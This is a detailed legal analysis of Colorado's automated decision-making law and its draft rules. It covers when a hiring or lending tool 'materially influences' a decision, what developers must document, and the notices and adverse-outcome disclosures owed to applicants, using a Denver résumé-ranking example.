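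The "significantly larger role" test also has a weakness, because a factor with little weight can still decide a close case. Suppose an employer scores candidates out of 100, with up to 45 points for an interview, 45 for a work sample and 10 from a tool. Two finalists each earn 80 points from the interview and work sample combined. The tool gives one finalist 6 points and the other 3, so the employer hires the first, 86 to 83. The tool's score determined who got the job, even though the human assessments played a much larger role overall.

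This looks like material influence under the statute, because a factor that breaks a tie is not trivial and it clearly affected the outcome. The employer could argue under Standard 2 that the score was de minimis. The Department would have some room to disagree, because the August text provides only that such a factor "may be" de minimis. An employer that uses a tool to break ties should assume the tool is covered.

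### Does agreement with the tool prove anything?

The Chamber objected most to the interim draft's condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argues that this condition "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the tool for separate reasons, and this will happen more often the better the tool and the reviewer are. The presumption would then apply even when a good reviewer had reached the right conclusion independently. Crenshaw adds that the condition reduces the incentive to conduct human review and ignores the statute's requirement that the output affect the outcome.

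When an employer turns away most applicants, a rejection will usually agree with any tool that also ranks most of them low, so agreement is very poor evidence that the tool influenced the decision. Suppose a recruiter picks 20 of 200 résumés without seeing any scores, and a tool picks its own top 20 at random. On average, only two people will be on both lists, and 162 will be on neither. The recruiter has rejected 180 people, and for 162 of them, or 90%, the rejection matches the tool's low ranking.

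But the interim draft required more than agreement. The output also had to have reached the decision-maker or screened what the decision-maker saw, and in the example it did neither. The agreement condition narrows the presumption, so deleting it and changing nothing else would leave the Chamber's members worse off. Without it, a recruiter who looked at the scores would face a presumption for all 180 rejections, including those of the 18 people the tool had placed in its top 20.

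Crenshaw's full proposal avoids this problem by replacing the trigger with the factors that the draft used for rebuttal, such as the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. But this could shift the burden of proof from the deployer, which had to show under the draft that its review was adequate, to the attorney general, who would have to show that it wasn't. The deployer knows who looked at the file, for how long and with what notes. An applicant who received only a short rejection email knows none of this, and the attorney general would have to investigate to find out. It is reasonable to put the burden on the deployer because it has the evidence, even if the trigger is crude.

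The complaint about incentives is weaker against Standard 2 than it would have been against Standard 1. Under Standard 2, a deployer can take a decision outside the Act by having a qualified person study other information and keeping evidence that they did, which is a fairly strong reason to conduct human review. Under Standard 1, a decision would usually have remained within the Act if a careful reviewer had seen the score and given it some weight.

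It is also unclear whether the rules still include the agreement condition. Staney's account of the adopted presumption mentions the kind of output and the deployer's review of it but not agreement, and the hiring example relies on the manager having seen the score. A decision that goes against the output now appears as rebuttal evidence, which would be unnecessary if the presumption arose only when the decision agreed with the output. But Standard 1 contained both the agreement condition and this form of rebuttal in August, so this proves little. A cautious deployer should assume that the presumption arises whenever the decision-maker has seen the score.

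Consumer groups EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay took the opposing side on the definition of "materially influence" in their July answers to the Department's first questions. The structure of the Act gives a good reason for a low threshold, because coverage brings notice, an explanation and a chance at reconsideration but does not stop the company from using the tool. A company that wrongly treats a tool as covered sends some unnecessary notices, but when it wrongly treats one as outside the Act, the applicant may never learn that software was involved and has no way to challenge the company's decision that the Act doesn't apply.

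People are also poor judges of what influenced them. A manager who sees "61 out of 100" before opening a résumé may read it less generously and sincerely believe that the score made no difference. Under Standard 2, a later review of other information counts as a rebuttal even if the reviewer formed no view before seeing the score. Standard 1 was better designed on this point because its clearest example of rebuttal evidence was a judgment recorded before the score was available.

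A very low threshold would also cause problems. If every glance at a score brought a decision within the Act, nearly every application would carry the same notice and people would stop reading it. Companies would also get no credit for careful human work. Standard 2 avoids that, but it would protect applicants better if deployers had to show that reviewers formed their own view before they saw the score. Employers are free to hide the scores until then, which would also give them much better evidence that the reviewers did so.

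### California's higher threshold

In July, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked the Department to move toward California's threshold, which a tool meets only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. CCIA said Colorado's threshold was significantly lower and warned that companies would face conflicting requirements in different states.

The Department could not have adopted a rule that covered only tools that replace people. The legislature authorized it to clarify how the definition of "materially influences" applies, not to rewrite it, and that definition covers outputs that play more than a minimal role in a decision. Such a rule would also conflict with the definition of ADMT, which includes tools that only guide or assist a decision.

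Standard 2 nevertheless resembles the California test for human involvement that Zweifel-Keegan describes, because the reviewer's competence, authority and use of other information are relevant to both. In California these factors determine whether a human was involved, while in Colorado they are evidence of how little the output mattered.

California and Colorado differ when a competent person reviews everything and then mostly follows the software. Suppose a loan officer understands the risk score, reads the whole file, is free to approve the loan, and denies it mainly because of the score. By Zweifel-Keegan's description, California would treat this as human involvement, so the software would not be ADMT there. Colorado's law covers the software because the score was a substantial factor in the denial. A reviewer in California also has to understand the output, while one in Colorado has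 to understand the subject well enough to decide from the other information.

A company that operates in both California and Colorado can use one review process, but for Colorado its records should also show what other information outweighed the score and why. A form on which the reviewer ticks "I considered the score and the file" would prove little in Colorado, though it might help in California.

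### The applicant ranked 140th

The Denver employer's rejection on March 1, 2027 clearly meets both statutory conditions. The recruiter read only the top 20 résumés, so nobody opened the résumé of the applicant whom the tool ranked 140th. The ranking was the only factor in this applicant's rejection, and it affected the outcome by constraining whom the recruiter considered. The decision would meet both conditions even if a court struck down the rule that creates the presumption, for example because it found that the attorney general had no authority to write it yet.

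The employer might argue that the recruiter never saw the score of 61. Under Standard 1, evidence that the decision-maker did not view the output could have helped rebut the presumption. But the recruiter never reached this applicant because of the ranking, and the August presumption expressly covered outputs that screen what a decision-maker sees. The adopted text that Staney quotes refers to review by "the Deployer", whereas the August text referred to the decision-maker. An employer whose recruiter opened the ranked list to find the top 20 has very likely reviewed it.

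Calling the top-20 limit a consistent cutoff would not help the employer either, because the limit applies to the tool's own ranking. Suppose the employer learns in April that the applicant lacked a license the job required. That would not be a good defense, because nobody checked for the license in March, and a reason the employer discovers later is not evidence of how it made the decision. It would have had a good defense if it had checked everyone for the license before ranking them.

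If the recruiter reads the résumés of the 20 people at the top, interviews several and hires one, the other 19 lost out despite a high ranking. At least for those near the very top, the employer can show that the recruiter reviewed them independently and decided against the tool's output. The law could therefore cover the tool's use for the 180 people nobody considered, but arguably not for some of the 19. Few employers would want to rely on this distinction, because they have to give notice before they use the tool, when they don't yet know how it will rank each person.

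Now suppose that the recruiter reads all 200 résumés before seeing any score. The result depends on what happens next.

If the recruiter records a final decision on each applicant and opens the scores only afterward, to see how well the tool performs, nobody has used the tool's output to make the decisions, so the statutory definition isn't met. The presumption doesn't arise either, because the recruiter reviewed the output after deciding.

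If the recruiter makes notes on all 200 and then looks at the scores before choosing the final 20, the presumption probably arises, because the recruiter saw the scores during the decision. The employer could rebut it for the applicant who scored 61 with dated notes showing that the recruiter had already found the applicant's experience too thin. Rebutting it would be harder for applicants the notes describe as borderline, because the recruiter may have used the scores to decide those cases.

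If the notes put the applicant among the best 20 and the recruiter dropped the applicant after seeing the score of 61, the employer's records would show that the score changed the result. The Act would still cover that decision even if the recruiter had read every résumé first.

In each of these versions, the employer also has to show that the reading was genuine. Staney points out that employers bought these tools to get through applications faster, and that "Colorado now reads that speed as evidence". At three minutes each, 200 résumés take ten hours to read. If the employer's system shows that the recruiter opened all 200 in 40 minutes, or 12 seconds each, the employer will struggle to prove that the recruiter had the time reasonably necessary for an independent review.

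## What developers must tell deployers

From January 1, 2027, Section 1702 of SB 26-189 requires developers to make five kinds of information available to each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand, and to send notice when something important changes. This includes information that an employer renting a résumé-ranking tool usually can't learn from using it, such as what data the vendor trained it on and which kinds of résumé it handles poorly. The duty applies no matter when the customer bought the tool, so a vendor must also provide documentation to an employer that has used its product since 2025.

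The Colorado Department of Law's August draft adds detail in Rule 4, which covers products built from other companies' tools, and Rule 5, which covers the documentation. The adopted versions may differ. Because both rules are optional, a company could challenge them as written too early.

### Which tools need documentation

A developer owes documentation only for tools offered for consequential decisions. Configuring a tool for such decisions is enough to trigger this duty, although FPF describes it in terms of marketing and advertising. For example, if a company advertises its product only as "document analysis" software but its engineers set it up to rank one customer's job applicants, the company owes that customer documentation.

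Under section 1702(5), the duty can also apply when a developer knows how a customer is using its product and that use is permitted. For example, a vendor licenses a personality test for "any human resources purpose", expecting companies to use it for team training. The vendor then learns from a support call that one employer uses it to choose whom to hire. The license allows this, so the vendor has to document the test.

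The vendor could argue that a license for any HR purpose is too general to trigger the disclosure duties, because subsection (3) separately limits them to tools marketed, licensed or otherwise offered for consequential decisions. But a court would have good reason to reject that reading, because it would leave the provision on awareness with almost nothing to cover.

### What the résumé-tool vendor would write

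The left column below follows the list in SB 26-189, and the right column shows what the vendor in the Denver example might write.

| What the Act requires | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses | "Ranks applicants for office jobs by comparing résumés with a job description. Do not use it to set pay or to choose whom to lay off." |
| Categories of training data, to the extent known | "Résumés and job descriptions from past customers, with records of whom they hired. These include work histories and education. We do not know what data our supplier used to train the module that extracts text." |
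| Known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which deployers should not use the tool | "Scores are less reliable for two-column résumés, foreign qualifications and long gaps between jobs. Do not use it for jobs where most applicants are changing careers." |
| Instructions for use, monitoring and meaningful human review | "Each quarter, compare scores with how new hires performed, and open 20 résumés from the bottom half of a ranking. Reviewers should read the résumé before they see the score." |
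| Information the deployer needs for its own notices and disclosures | "Product name, version number and our company name. The tool uses the résumé and the application form, and no outside data." |

Rule 5 in the August draft would make some of these entries more specific. A developer would have to name the types of consequential decision the tool is intended for and those it is not, so "supports HR teams" would not be enough. It would also have to describe the training data well enough to give deployers "a meaningful understanding", including whether any of it counts as sensitive or biometric data under Colorado's privacy statute. If the vendor had also trained the tool on face scans from video interviews, "applicant data" would be too vague. The vendor would still only have to describe categories of data, without naming its datasets or handing them over.

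The Act is much weaker on problems that the developer hasn't looked for. It requires the developer to disclose "known" harmful uses and "known" limitations, and to describe training data "to the extent known". A vendor that never compared the scores of older and younger applicants has no disparity to report, and its documentation may look better than that of a competitor who ran the comparison and found one. The legislature could have required disclosure of what a developer "knows or reasonably should know", a phrase it used in the definition of a material update. Rule 5.2 helps a little by requiring developers to give deployers "accurate expectations" of the known limitations and risks, so a vendor that hasn't tested its product would be unwise to call it fair. An employer should ask the vendor which tests it has run.

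Sections 1703 to 1705 do not require the employer to follow the instructions it receives. The Denver recruiter read only the top 20 résumés and ignored the advice to open some from the bottom half. That alone does not violate those sections, though it could matter if the applicant sues for discrimination.

Under the last item in the table, a developer must supply more as the deployer's own duties increase. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft's Rule 7.6 requires deployers to identify sources of personal data by name, including individual data brokers, and presumes that a deployer knows which sources its vendor uses. If the vendor supplemented résumés with work histories from a broker, the employer would need the broker's name, so the vendor would have to supply it.

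The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records", because tracing each source may be impossible and could expose trade secrets. That is a fair complaint about data that has passed through several brokers, but a vendor knows whom it pays for data. As a fallback, the Chamber would have deployers name only whoever supplied the information to them directly. For many employers that would be the vendor, so a rejected applicant would never learn about any broker the vendor used.

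### Finding the reasons for a single score

General documentation doesn't explain why one applicant scored 61. If the applicant asks for a human review, the Act's definition of meaningful human review requires the reviewer to have access to enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". The employer usually has to get that information from the vendor. But the provision requiring vendors to supply what deployers need for compliance refers only to section 1704, on notices and disclosures, and not to section 1705, which contains the right to human review.

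The employer's best argument under the statute is that the vendor must give instructions for meaningful human review, and that instructions are inadequate if nobody following them can find the principal factors. Rule 5.2 in the August draft supports this argument by providing that a developer "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for determining the reasoning and primary factors behind an output that materially influenced a specific decision.

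How hard it is to explain a score depends on the tool. If the tool uses a fixed points formula, the vendor can show the points. For a machine-learning model, the vendor might provide a screen that lists the inputs that moved the score most, or tell the reviewer to change one input and run the résumé again. If deleting a two-year career gap raises the score from 58 to 70, the gap lowered the original score. Language models need more care, because a model asked to explain its score will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason determined the score.

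The words "should" and "as appropriate" allow a vendor to answer that it has no reliable method. The employer's reviewers may then be unable to review the tool's scores properly, so the employer ought to settle this before signing the contract.

### What a developer can withhold

Section 1702 requires the developer to provide its documentation in a way that protects trade secrets and information that other laws keep confidential. A developer that withholds something the deployer needs for its disclosures must notify the deployer.

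Rule 5.3 in the August draft is stricter. It allows a developer to withhold such information only if it is a trade secret or legally protected, and requires the developer to cite the legal authority for withholding it. A developer could not withhold information just because its contract doesn't cover it. A developer with a trade secret must also provide a substitute that satisfies section 1702 without revealing the secret. For example, the résumé-tool vendor could keep its exact weights secret but would have to tell the employer that experience in similar jobs counts most.

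Developers might object that the statute lets them withhold information if they give notice, while the rule also makes them supply a substitute. The Department can reasonably answer that the statute requires the information to be in a form "that protects trade secrets", which suggests that the legislature expected developers to find a safe way to describe their tools. The rule would be harder to justify where no useful substitute exists, as might happen if the secret is the identity of a data source.

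### When the tool changes

The developer must notify each deployer "within a reasonable time" of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to the tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. An update is material if the developer knows or reasonably should know that it is likely to materially affect the tool's stated intended use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. Changes to the model, default settings or documentation can all be material updates.

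Routine maintenance, bug fixes and cosmetic changes, such as a new logo, don't count as material updates unless they have such an effect. For example, fixing a tool that misreads employment dates can be a material update if the correction moves many applicants up or down the ranking. A new default that hides everyone who scores below 50 can also be one, even if the scores stay the same.

Tools that adjust themselves continuously are a harder case. If a model changes slightly every night based on recruiters' choices, each change may be immaterial, but after a year the model could rank people quite differently. The definition refers to an "update, patch, release, revision, or new version", which fits software that comes in separate releases. A sensible vendor would compare the current model with the last one it documented and send notice once the difference is significant.

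Neither the statute nor Rule 5 in the August draft defines a reasonable time, but the deployer's own deadlines suggest one. Suppose the vendor retrains the model on February 10, 2027, and the tool ranks the 200 Denver applicants a week later. The employer has until March 31 to explain the March 1 rejection. If the vendor's notice arrives in April, the employer will have explained the rejection without knowing that the model had changed.

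A developer can put the details in public release notes if it also notifies each deployer directly that the notes have been published, for example by emailing a link. A changelog that customers have to remember to check is not enough. The developer must keep its changelogs and notices for at least three years.

### Products built on another company's model

The statute is hard to apply to hiring tools that contain another company's technology. A company that makes a component for covered ADMT is a developer, but section 1702 requires developers to give documentation to the deployers of "a covered ADMT developed by the developer", and the component maker may have built only part of one. Even if the duty applies, the component maker owes the documentation to employers it may never have dealt with, and not to the company that builds the component into a product.

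Rule 4.2 in the August draft covers midstream developers, which build another company's covered ADMT into their own products. They would have to "reasonably obtain" the upstream developer's documentation and make all of it available to their own customers, but the rule wouldn't require the upstream developer to provide it.

The draft also has two smaller defects. It refers to documentation created under section 1704, which contains the deployer's disclosures, but the correct reference must be section 1702. It also seems to cover sales to deployers only if they "further configure" the product before using it, perhaps by entering their own hiring criteria, even though an employer that uses the product as delivered needs the documentation just as much.

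Suppose the Denver employer's tool is an application that sends each résumé to another company's general language model, with instructions to score it out of 100. The company selling the application is a developer, but what it can get from the model's maker depends on how the maker offers the model.

The model's maker is also a developer if it advertises the model for screening applicants or signs a contract with the seller that names this use. The seller should ask for the maker's documentation and pass it on to the employer.

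If the maker forbids using its model for hiring decisions and doesn't know that the seller does so, it is probably not a developer, and there would be no documentation under section 1702. The seller can still collect what the maker publishes voluntarily, such as a usage policy or a technical report. But a general report may describe the training data only as web pages and licensed text, and may include test results for mathematics and programming but not for scoring résumés.

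The seller's own duties stay the same. It must describe the training data as far as it knows, which may mean only stating that the model's maker has disclosed little. It must also disclose the limitations it knows about, including any the maker has published. If it knows that the maker forbids using the model for hiring decisions, it arguably has to disclose that too, as a circumstance in which deployers should not use the tool.

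Updates cause a similar problem because résumé scores may change suddenly when the maker replaces the model with a newer one. The seller must notify employers if it should realize that such a change is likely, but a maker that is not a developer has no duty under the Act to warn the seller. The seller can protect itself by using a fixed version of the model, where the maker offers one, and by rescoring sample résumés with the new model before it switches. The Act doesn't require either precaution, and without them an employer could know less about the model that scores résumés than about the rest of the product.

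### What the Act leaves out

The documentation required by Section 1702 goes to the developer's customers, and a rejected job applicant sees only what the employer passes on. The section does not require a developer to test its tool for bias, hire an auditor or publish anything.

The section also doesn't give the attorney general a specific right to the documents. The 2024 Act, as set out in an amending bill in the Colorado General Assembly, would have let the attorney general require a developer to hand over its documentation within 90 days, and would have exempted that documentation from disclosure under the state's open records law. The attorney general must now rely on the general powers in the Consumer Protection Act.

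In August, the Department sought comments on what developers should disclose about training data, limitations, risks and testing, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. Rule 5 in the draft published that month covers the first three but does not require developers to disclose test results. In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay had asked for a rule requiring risk assessments before companies deploy ADMT, and for specific guidance on data disclosures.

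A rule requiring risk assessments would be difficult to defend in court, because the legislature had just removed mandatory impact assessments from the law and the attorney general may only implement and clarify what remains. A rule on disclosing existing tests would be easier to defend. A vendor whose test showed lower scores for older applicants already has to report that as a known limitation. If it also had to list the tests that found no problems, or state that it had run none, employers could distinguish a tool that passed its tests from an untested one.

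## Notice before the tool is used

A developer's documentation goes to the employer, so applicants first learn about the tool, if at all, from a notice that the employer must give before using it. Under section 1704(1), the notice must be "clear and conspicuous," tell people that the deployer "used or will use" a covered ADMT in a decision about them, and explain how they can find out more.

The duty doesn't depend on how the decision turns out. The Denver employer must give the notice to all 200 applicants, including the one it hires, who will probably receive nothing else under the Act.

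### When the notice is due

The deployer must give notice before it uses the tool to materially influence the decision, which can be later than when the software computes a score. Suppose the tool scores résumés overnight and the recruiter opens the ranking at nine the next morning. An email to the applicants at eight would arguably be in time, which may be why the Act refers to a tool the deployer "used" as well as one it "will use". If the software rejects applicants as it scores them, the notice must come before the scoring. Few employers have any reason to wait until just before the deadline, because they can post the notice where people apply.

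Employers can easily overlook people who applied before the Act took effect. If someone applies on December 10, 2026 and the employer decides on January 5, 2027, the Act covers the decision. An employer that adds a notice to its application page on January 1 will miss this person, who has no reason to visit the page again. The employer should post the notice earlier or email everyone whose application is still open.

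### A link on the application page

Under section 1704(2), a deployer meets the notice requirement by "maintaining a prominent public notice" that people can reasonably find where they interact with it. It doesn't have to send the notice to anyone. A link or a posted sign is enough if it is reasonably close to the interaction or transaction in which a consequential decision "may occur". An employer can therefore cover every applicant with one standing notice, without predicting whose application the tool will affect.

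The Denver employer could put two sentences above the "submit" button: "We use software to score and rank applications, and the ranking affects which résumés we read. Follow this link to find out how to get more information." This is more than the Act requires. It would probably be enough to write "We use automated decision-making technology in hiring decisions" and include the same link. A link labeled "Legal" at the bottom of the company's home page would probably not meet the requirement, because it is neither prominent nor close to the application.

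Subsection (1) requires a statement that the deployer used or will use the tool. Many companies will be tempted to write that they "may use" automated tools, which is true whether or not they use them. But an employer that ranks every application with a tool knows that it will use it. The employer could point out that "may" appears in subsection (2), but there the word describes whether a decision will occur. "May" is easier to defend for a lender that runs only some applications through a model and can't tell in advance which ones.

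People who apply through a job board also miss a notice on the employer's own page. For them, the point of interaction is the job ad on the board, so the notice belongs in the ad. The employer could also put it in the automatic email that confirms each application, as long as the email goes out before anyone uses the ranking. If a recruiting agency runs the tool, applicants may see only the agency's website, so the employer should require by contract that the notice appear there.

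Some employers may worry that by posting a notice they concede that their tool is covered. The notice is some evidence that they use the tool in these decisions, but it doesn't establish that the tool influenced a particular decision. An employer that posts a notice can still show that its recruiter rejected someone on other grounds.

### Asking for more before the decision

The notice must include instructions for obtaining "the additional information described in this section". Section 1704 describes one set of additional information, in subsection (3): the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. But under subsection (3), people can request this information only after an adverse outcome. It is unclear whether someone who reads the notice can request it before the employer has made a decision.

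The best argument that people can obtain the information before an adverse outcome is that instructions for obtaining it make little sense if nobody can obtain it yet. The Act also requires the notice for people who will never have an adverse outcome. But the section neither requires a deployer to answer an early request nor sets a deadline for an answer. Zweifel-Keegan describes the more detailed disclosure as coming after an adverse outcome, which fits the narrower reading that people can obtain the information only then. On that reading, the employer could comply by writing, "If we reject your application, we will explain how to request more information."

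The narrower reading is probably correct, but an employer can easily avoid the dispute by listing the tool's name, version and developer, and the categories of data, on the linked page. These details are the same for all 200 applicants, and the employer will have to give them to any rejected applicant who asks.

### Paper forms and people who never applied

A landlord who uses paper applications can comply with a posted notice instead of a link. A sign on the leasing office counter should work for people who fill in the form there, but many will take the form home, so it is safer to print the notice on the form, just above the signature line. If the instructions give only a web address, the landlord should add a phone number for applicants without internet access.

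Companies also use software to assess people who haven't applied for anything. For example, a bank might run a model on its customers each month to decide whose checking accounts to close. These customers interact with the bank through its app, its branches and their statements, so a notice in those places would probably satisfy subsection (2). An employer that uses software to choose whom to promote could post the notice on the internal site where employees check their pay and schedules.

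The posting option works badly for people who have no contact with the company. Suppose an employer's software ranks 5,000 professional profiles and the recruiter invites the top 30 to apply. The other 4,970 people have never visited the employer's website, so a notice there would not be near any interaction with them. If the Act covers this ranking, subsection (1) still requires notice before the employer uses it, and the only reliable way to comply would be to message all 5,000 people first. Hardly any employer will do that, and most will instead argue that the ranking falls under the exclusion for "search". The impracticality of giving notice modestly supports that argument.

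Section 1704(7) excuses a disclosure to the extent that it would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of legally required programs for purposes such as fraud prevention or cybersecurity. A few companies may argue that even a short notice would reveal too much. A bank could use this provision to avoid disclosing which transactions raise suspicion, but it would have trouble using it to hide that it scores loan applications, because borrowers already assume it does.

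### What the notice can leave out

The notice doesn't have to explain how the tool works, which factors it weighs or whether a human will also look at the application. It doesn't have to name the tool, so an employer that switches vendors can leave the notice unchanged. The Act also gives people no right to refuse the tool, and an applicant who objects to it can only decide not to apply. (The Colorado Privacy Act separately lets people opt out of some profiling, but its definition of "consumer" excludes job applicants.)

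California's regulations, which take effect on the same day, require much more of companies whose software substantially replaces human decision-making. The table draws on Zweifel-Keegan's description of those regulations.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Latest time for the notice | Before the deployer uses the tool to influence the decision | When the business collects the personal information it will process, or earlier |
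| How the tool works | Nothing | Categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output and how the business uses it |
| Role of humans | Nothing | What the human does, and whether the output is the only factor |
| Refusing the tool | No right to refuse | How to opt out, and how the business decides about people who do |
| Other rights | How to obtain more information | How to get access to information about the tool, and a statement that the business may not retaliate |

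California doesn't require a business to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the requirement also doesn't apply to a hiring tool used solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The Denver employer's résumé ranker might qualify for this exception. A tool that also predicted how soon each applicant would quit arguably would not, because it would assess more than ability.

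A company that hires in both states can write a single notice, but it has to give it by California's earlier deadline. The confirmation email that works in Colorado is too late in California, because by then the employer has already collected the résumé. Unless the company is willing to offer everybody an opt-out, it should also make clear that the opt-out is only for Californians, so that it doesn't promise Colorado applicants a right they don't have.

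### Standards for every communication

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law had no separate rule on the pre-use notice, but Rule 3.2 set general standards for everything a deployer sends or shows to consumers under the Act, including this notice and answers to individual requests. The October renumbering began at Rule 6, so these standards are probably still in Rule 3 of the adopted rules, but their wording may have changed.

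The first standard is plain language that avoids technical and legal jargon and takes account of the reader's "vulnerabilities or unique characteristics". An employer that uses the statute's terms to write "We use a covered ADMT to materially influence consequential decisions" would include the required statement but fail this standard, because few applicants would understand it.

Deployers must make online notices accessible to people with disabilities by following recognized industry standards, such as version 2.2 of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. For example, if the employer puts its notice in an image, it has to add a text version that screen-reading software can read aloud. For offline notices, a deployer must explain how to get the information in another format, so the landlord's paper form should say how to request large print.

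The notice must be available in every language the company ordinarily uses with the public. A landlord who advertises apartments in English and Spanish needs the notice in both, while one who has only used English doesn't need a translation under this rule. However, section 1704(8) of the Act separately requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with limited English, "consistent with applicable state and federal law". If that phrase means deployers must do only what other laws already require, the English-only landlord may not have to do anything more. If the section sets its own standard, the landlord might have to offer a translation on request.

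Deployers must also provide the notice through the channels and interfaces they normally use to deal with people, and it must be readable on every device those people use, including phones. The employer's page does not meet this standard if it shows the notice beside the form on a laptop but hides it in a menu on a phone. A communication must be accurate, and the deployer may not write or present it in a misleading way. Because the rule covers presentation, it applies to design choices such as pale gray text on a white background or a link to the notice labeled "Our commitment to fair hiring".

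These standards may be easier to challenge for the pre-use notice than for the later disclosures. Neither set of mandatory rules covers this notice, and Rule 3.1 in the August draft relied only on the optional power and the old section 1707. If a court struck down Rule 3, the Act would still require deployers to give a clear and conspicuous notice and make it reasonably accessible.

### Is a posted notice enough?

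A deployer complies by posting the notice properly, even if nobody reads it. An applicant who does read it can do little in response. The Denver vendor, for example, warns in its documentation that scores are less reliable for résumés with two columns. An applicant could reformat a résumé in ten minutes, but the employer doesn't have to pass on the warning. And if most employers in a field rank résumés with software, an applicant can't realistically avoid it by declining to apply.

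The notice is more useful after a rejection. The Denver employer has until March 31 to explain its decision of March 1. If it doesn't, an applicant who saw the notice in February has a reason to complain to the attorney general, while one who never knew about the tool would probably assume that a recruiter had read the résumé. Public notices also let reporters, unions and the attorney general's staff see, without applying for anything, which companies use these tools. An applicant with a disability who knows about the software can ask for an accommodation before it scores them.

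In July, the consumer groups EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the Department for rules "closing some of the loopholes in the legislative text". In October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but said many of them would still let deployers avoid responsibility for harm. The posting option is open to a similar criticism, because a company can comply by posting a sentence that gives applicants no way to judge the tool or protect themselves from it.

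Businesses have mostly worried about cost and disruption. CCIA warned that ambiguities in the statute could "disrupt routine commercial and employment operations", and Crenshaw complained that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost. Both are weak objections to a posted notice, which takes a sentence and a link. A better argument for a light duty is that an employer can describe its tool only in general terms before the decision, and most people have more use for an explanation of their own rejection than for a page about software that may never affect them.

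That is a good reason to leave the detailed explanation until later, but not to omit facts that people can use only beforehand. Applicants could prepare better applications if they knew that software would rank the résumés, that nobody would open most of them and that unusual layouts lower the score. California already requires businesses to describe the human's role, and doing so in Colorado would add about a sentence to the notice. But the attorney general would have difficulty requiring that sentence by rule because the legislature specified what the notice must contain.

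## Disclosure after an adverse outcome

Section 1704(3) requires a deployer to give a consumer an individual explanation when a covered ADMT materially influenced a decision that had an "adverse outcome" for that consumer. The deployer has thirty days after the decision to provide it, whether or not the consumer asks. The Denver employer therefore owes an explanation to each applicant it rejects because of the tool's ranking, in addition to the notice that all 200 applicants see on the application page.

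The adopted rules keep the thirty-day deadline, according to Staney, but a deployer should check any other detail of the August draft against the adopted text.

### What counts as an adverse outcome

The first kind of adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends, revokes or materially reduces or restricts someone's access to an opportunity or service, or their eligibility, selection or pay. Rejecting a job application and closing a checking account both qualify. Giving someone less than they applied for can also qualify. In one of the August draft's examples, a student applies for a scholarship covering full tuition, room and board and receives half of the tuition. The Colorado Department of Law treated this as an adverse outcome, although the student is better off than before.

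An applicant can have an adverse outcome before the employer hires anyone. In another August example, an employer uses a tool to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The employer must give each of the other 77 a disclosure, or a federal notice that includes the same information about their rights. The Denver employer must likewise give a disclosure to the 180 people whose résumés nobody opened, even if it leaves the job vacant.

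The second kind of adverse outcome is a materially worse price, pay or other term than the company offers to "similarly situated consumers". The difference must also affect the person's access enough to meet the test for treating a price difference as a consequential decision. In the August draft's example, a landlord charges a tenant a $2,500 security deposit for a three-bedroom apartment. Other tenants paid $1,500 to $2,500 for units of the same size, and the tool set the higher amount because this tenant had no recent rental history.

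The Department compared tenants who rent the same size of apartment. The landlord might argue that a tenant without a rental history isn't "similarly situated" to tenants who have one, but the Department's comparison makes more sense. Software that follows a fixed formula always gives the same deposit to people with the same data, so under the landlord's reading this part of the definition would cover almost nothing. The Department's example doesn't address whether an extra $1,000 would keep this tenant from renting, though that matters under the statute. A landlord who can't tell should send the disclosure.

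Under the definition's odd last sentence, an outcome that imposes materially worse terms "materially influences" price or terms. This probably means only that a worse price counts as a material difference, because the sentence refers to the outcome of the decision, not the tool's output. A tenant could argue instead that it removes the need to show that the software mattered.

The August draft also included an example in which a bank sends a customer's overdue credit card debt to collections because software inferred that the customer was unlikely to pay. The draft's definition of financial services didn't mention collections. The adopted definition expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The decision is therefore in a covered domain, but a bank could still argue that changing who collects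 a debt doesn't deny or restrict anything.

### The deadline and the three parts

The thirty days run from the decision, not from the email announcing it. If the Denver employer had settled on its top 20 on February 22 and waited a week to tell everyone else, the decision would arguably date from February 22, and the disclosure would be due by March 24 instead of March 31.

Many employers stop replying to applicants instead of formally rejecting them. The deadline still applies, because an employer has made a decision once it stops considering an application. The date of that decision is hard to prove, though, so a careful employer will close every application and record the date.

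The disclosure has three parts:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the role the tool played in it;
- instructions and a simple process for requesting more information about the tool and its inputs; and
- an explanation of the rights to correct personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, and how to use them.

An employer can leave the version number out of the second part of the disclosure if its vendor never supplied one, but it must still describe the tool's role.

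The August draft required the deployer to send the disclosure in writing, by two methods if it had two ways of reaching the person. An employer could use email and regular mail, or email and a message in its applicant portal. If it had only an email address, email was enough. Printed disclosures had to use at least 12-point type. A disclosure counted as delivered when the deployer sent it, so a letter mailed on March 31 would be on time even if it arrived on April 3.

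### What the rules add

The statute requires a deployer to describe the tool's role, but doesn't expressly require it to explain why the tool scored someone badly. The August draft expressly required that explanation and added several other details.

| What the August draft required | Example based on the draft |
|---|---|
| The decision, with its effective date where there is one | The date on which a household's energy subsidy ends |
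| What the tool was for, what it did, and what people or other software did | The tool's score counted as much as the interviewers' scores |
| The principal reasons, stated specifically | Credit score and length of employment |
| Any inference among those reasons, and the data behind it | Socioeconomic status, inferred from work history and location |
| Any score or profile among those reasons, and the data behind it | A property damage risk of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score |
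| Any fact that led to an automatic denial | A felony conviction three years earlier |
| Any missing information that led to the outcome, and what the deployer would need | Five years of work history and current professional licenses |

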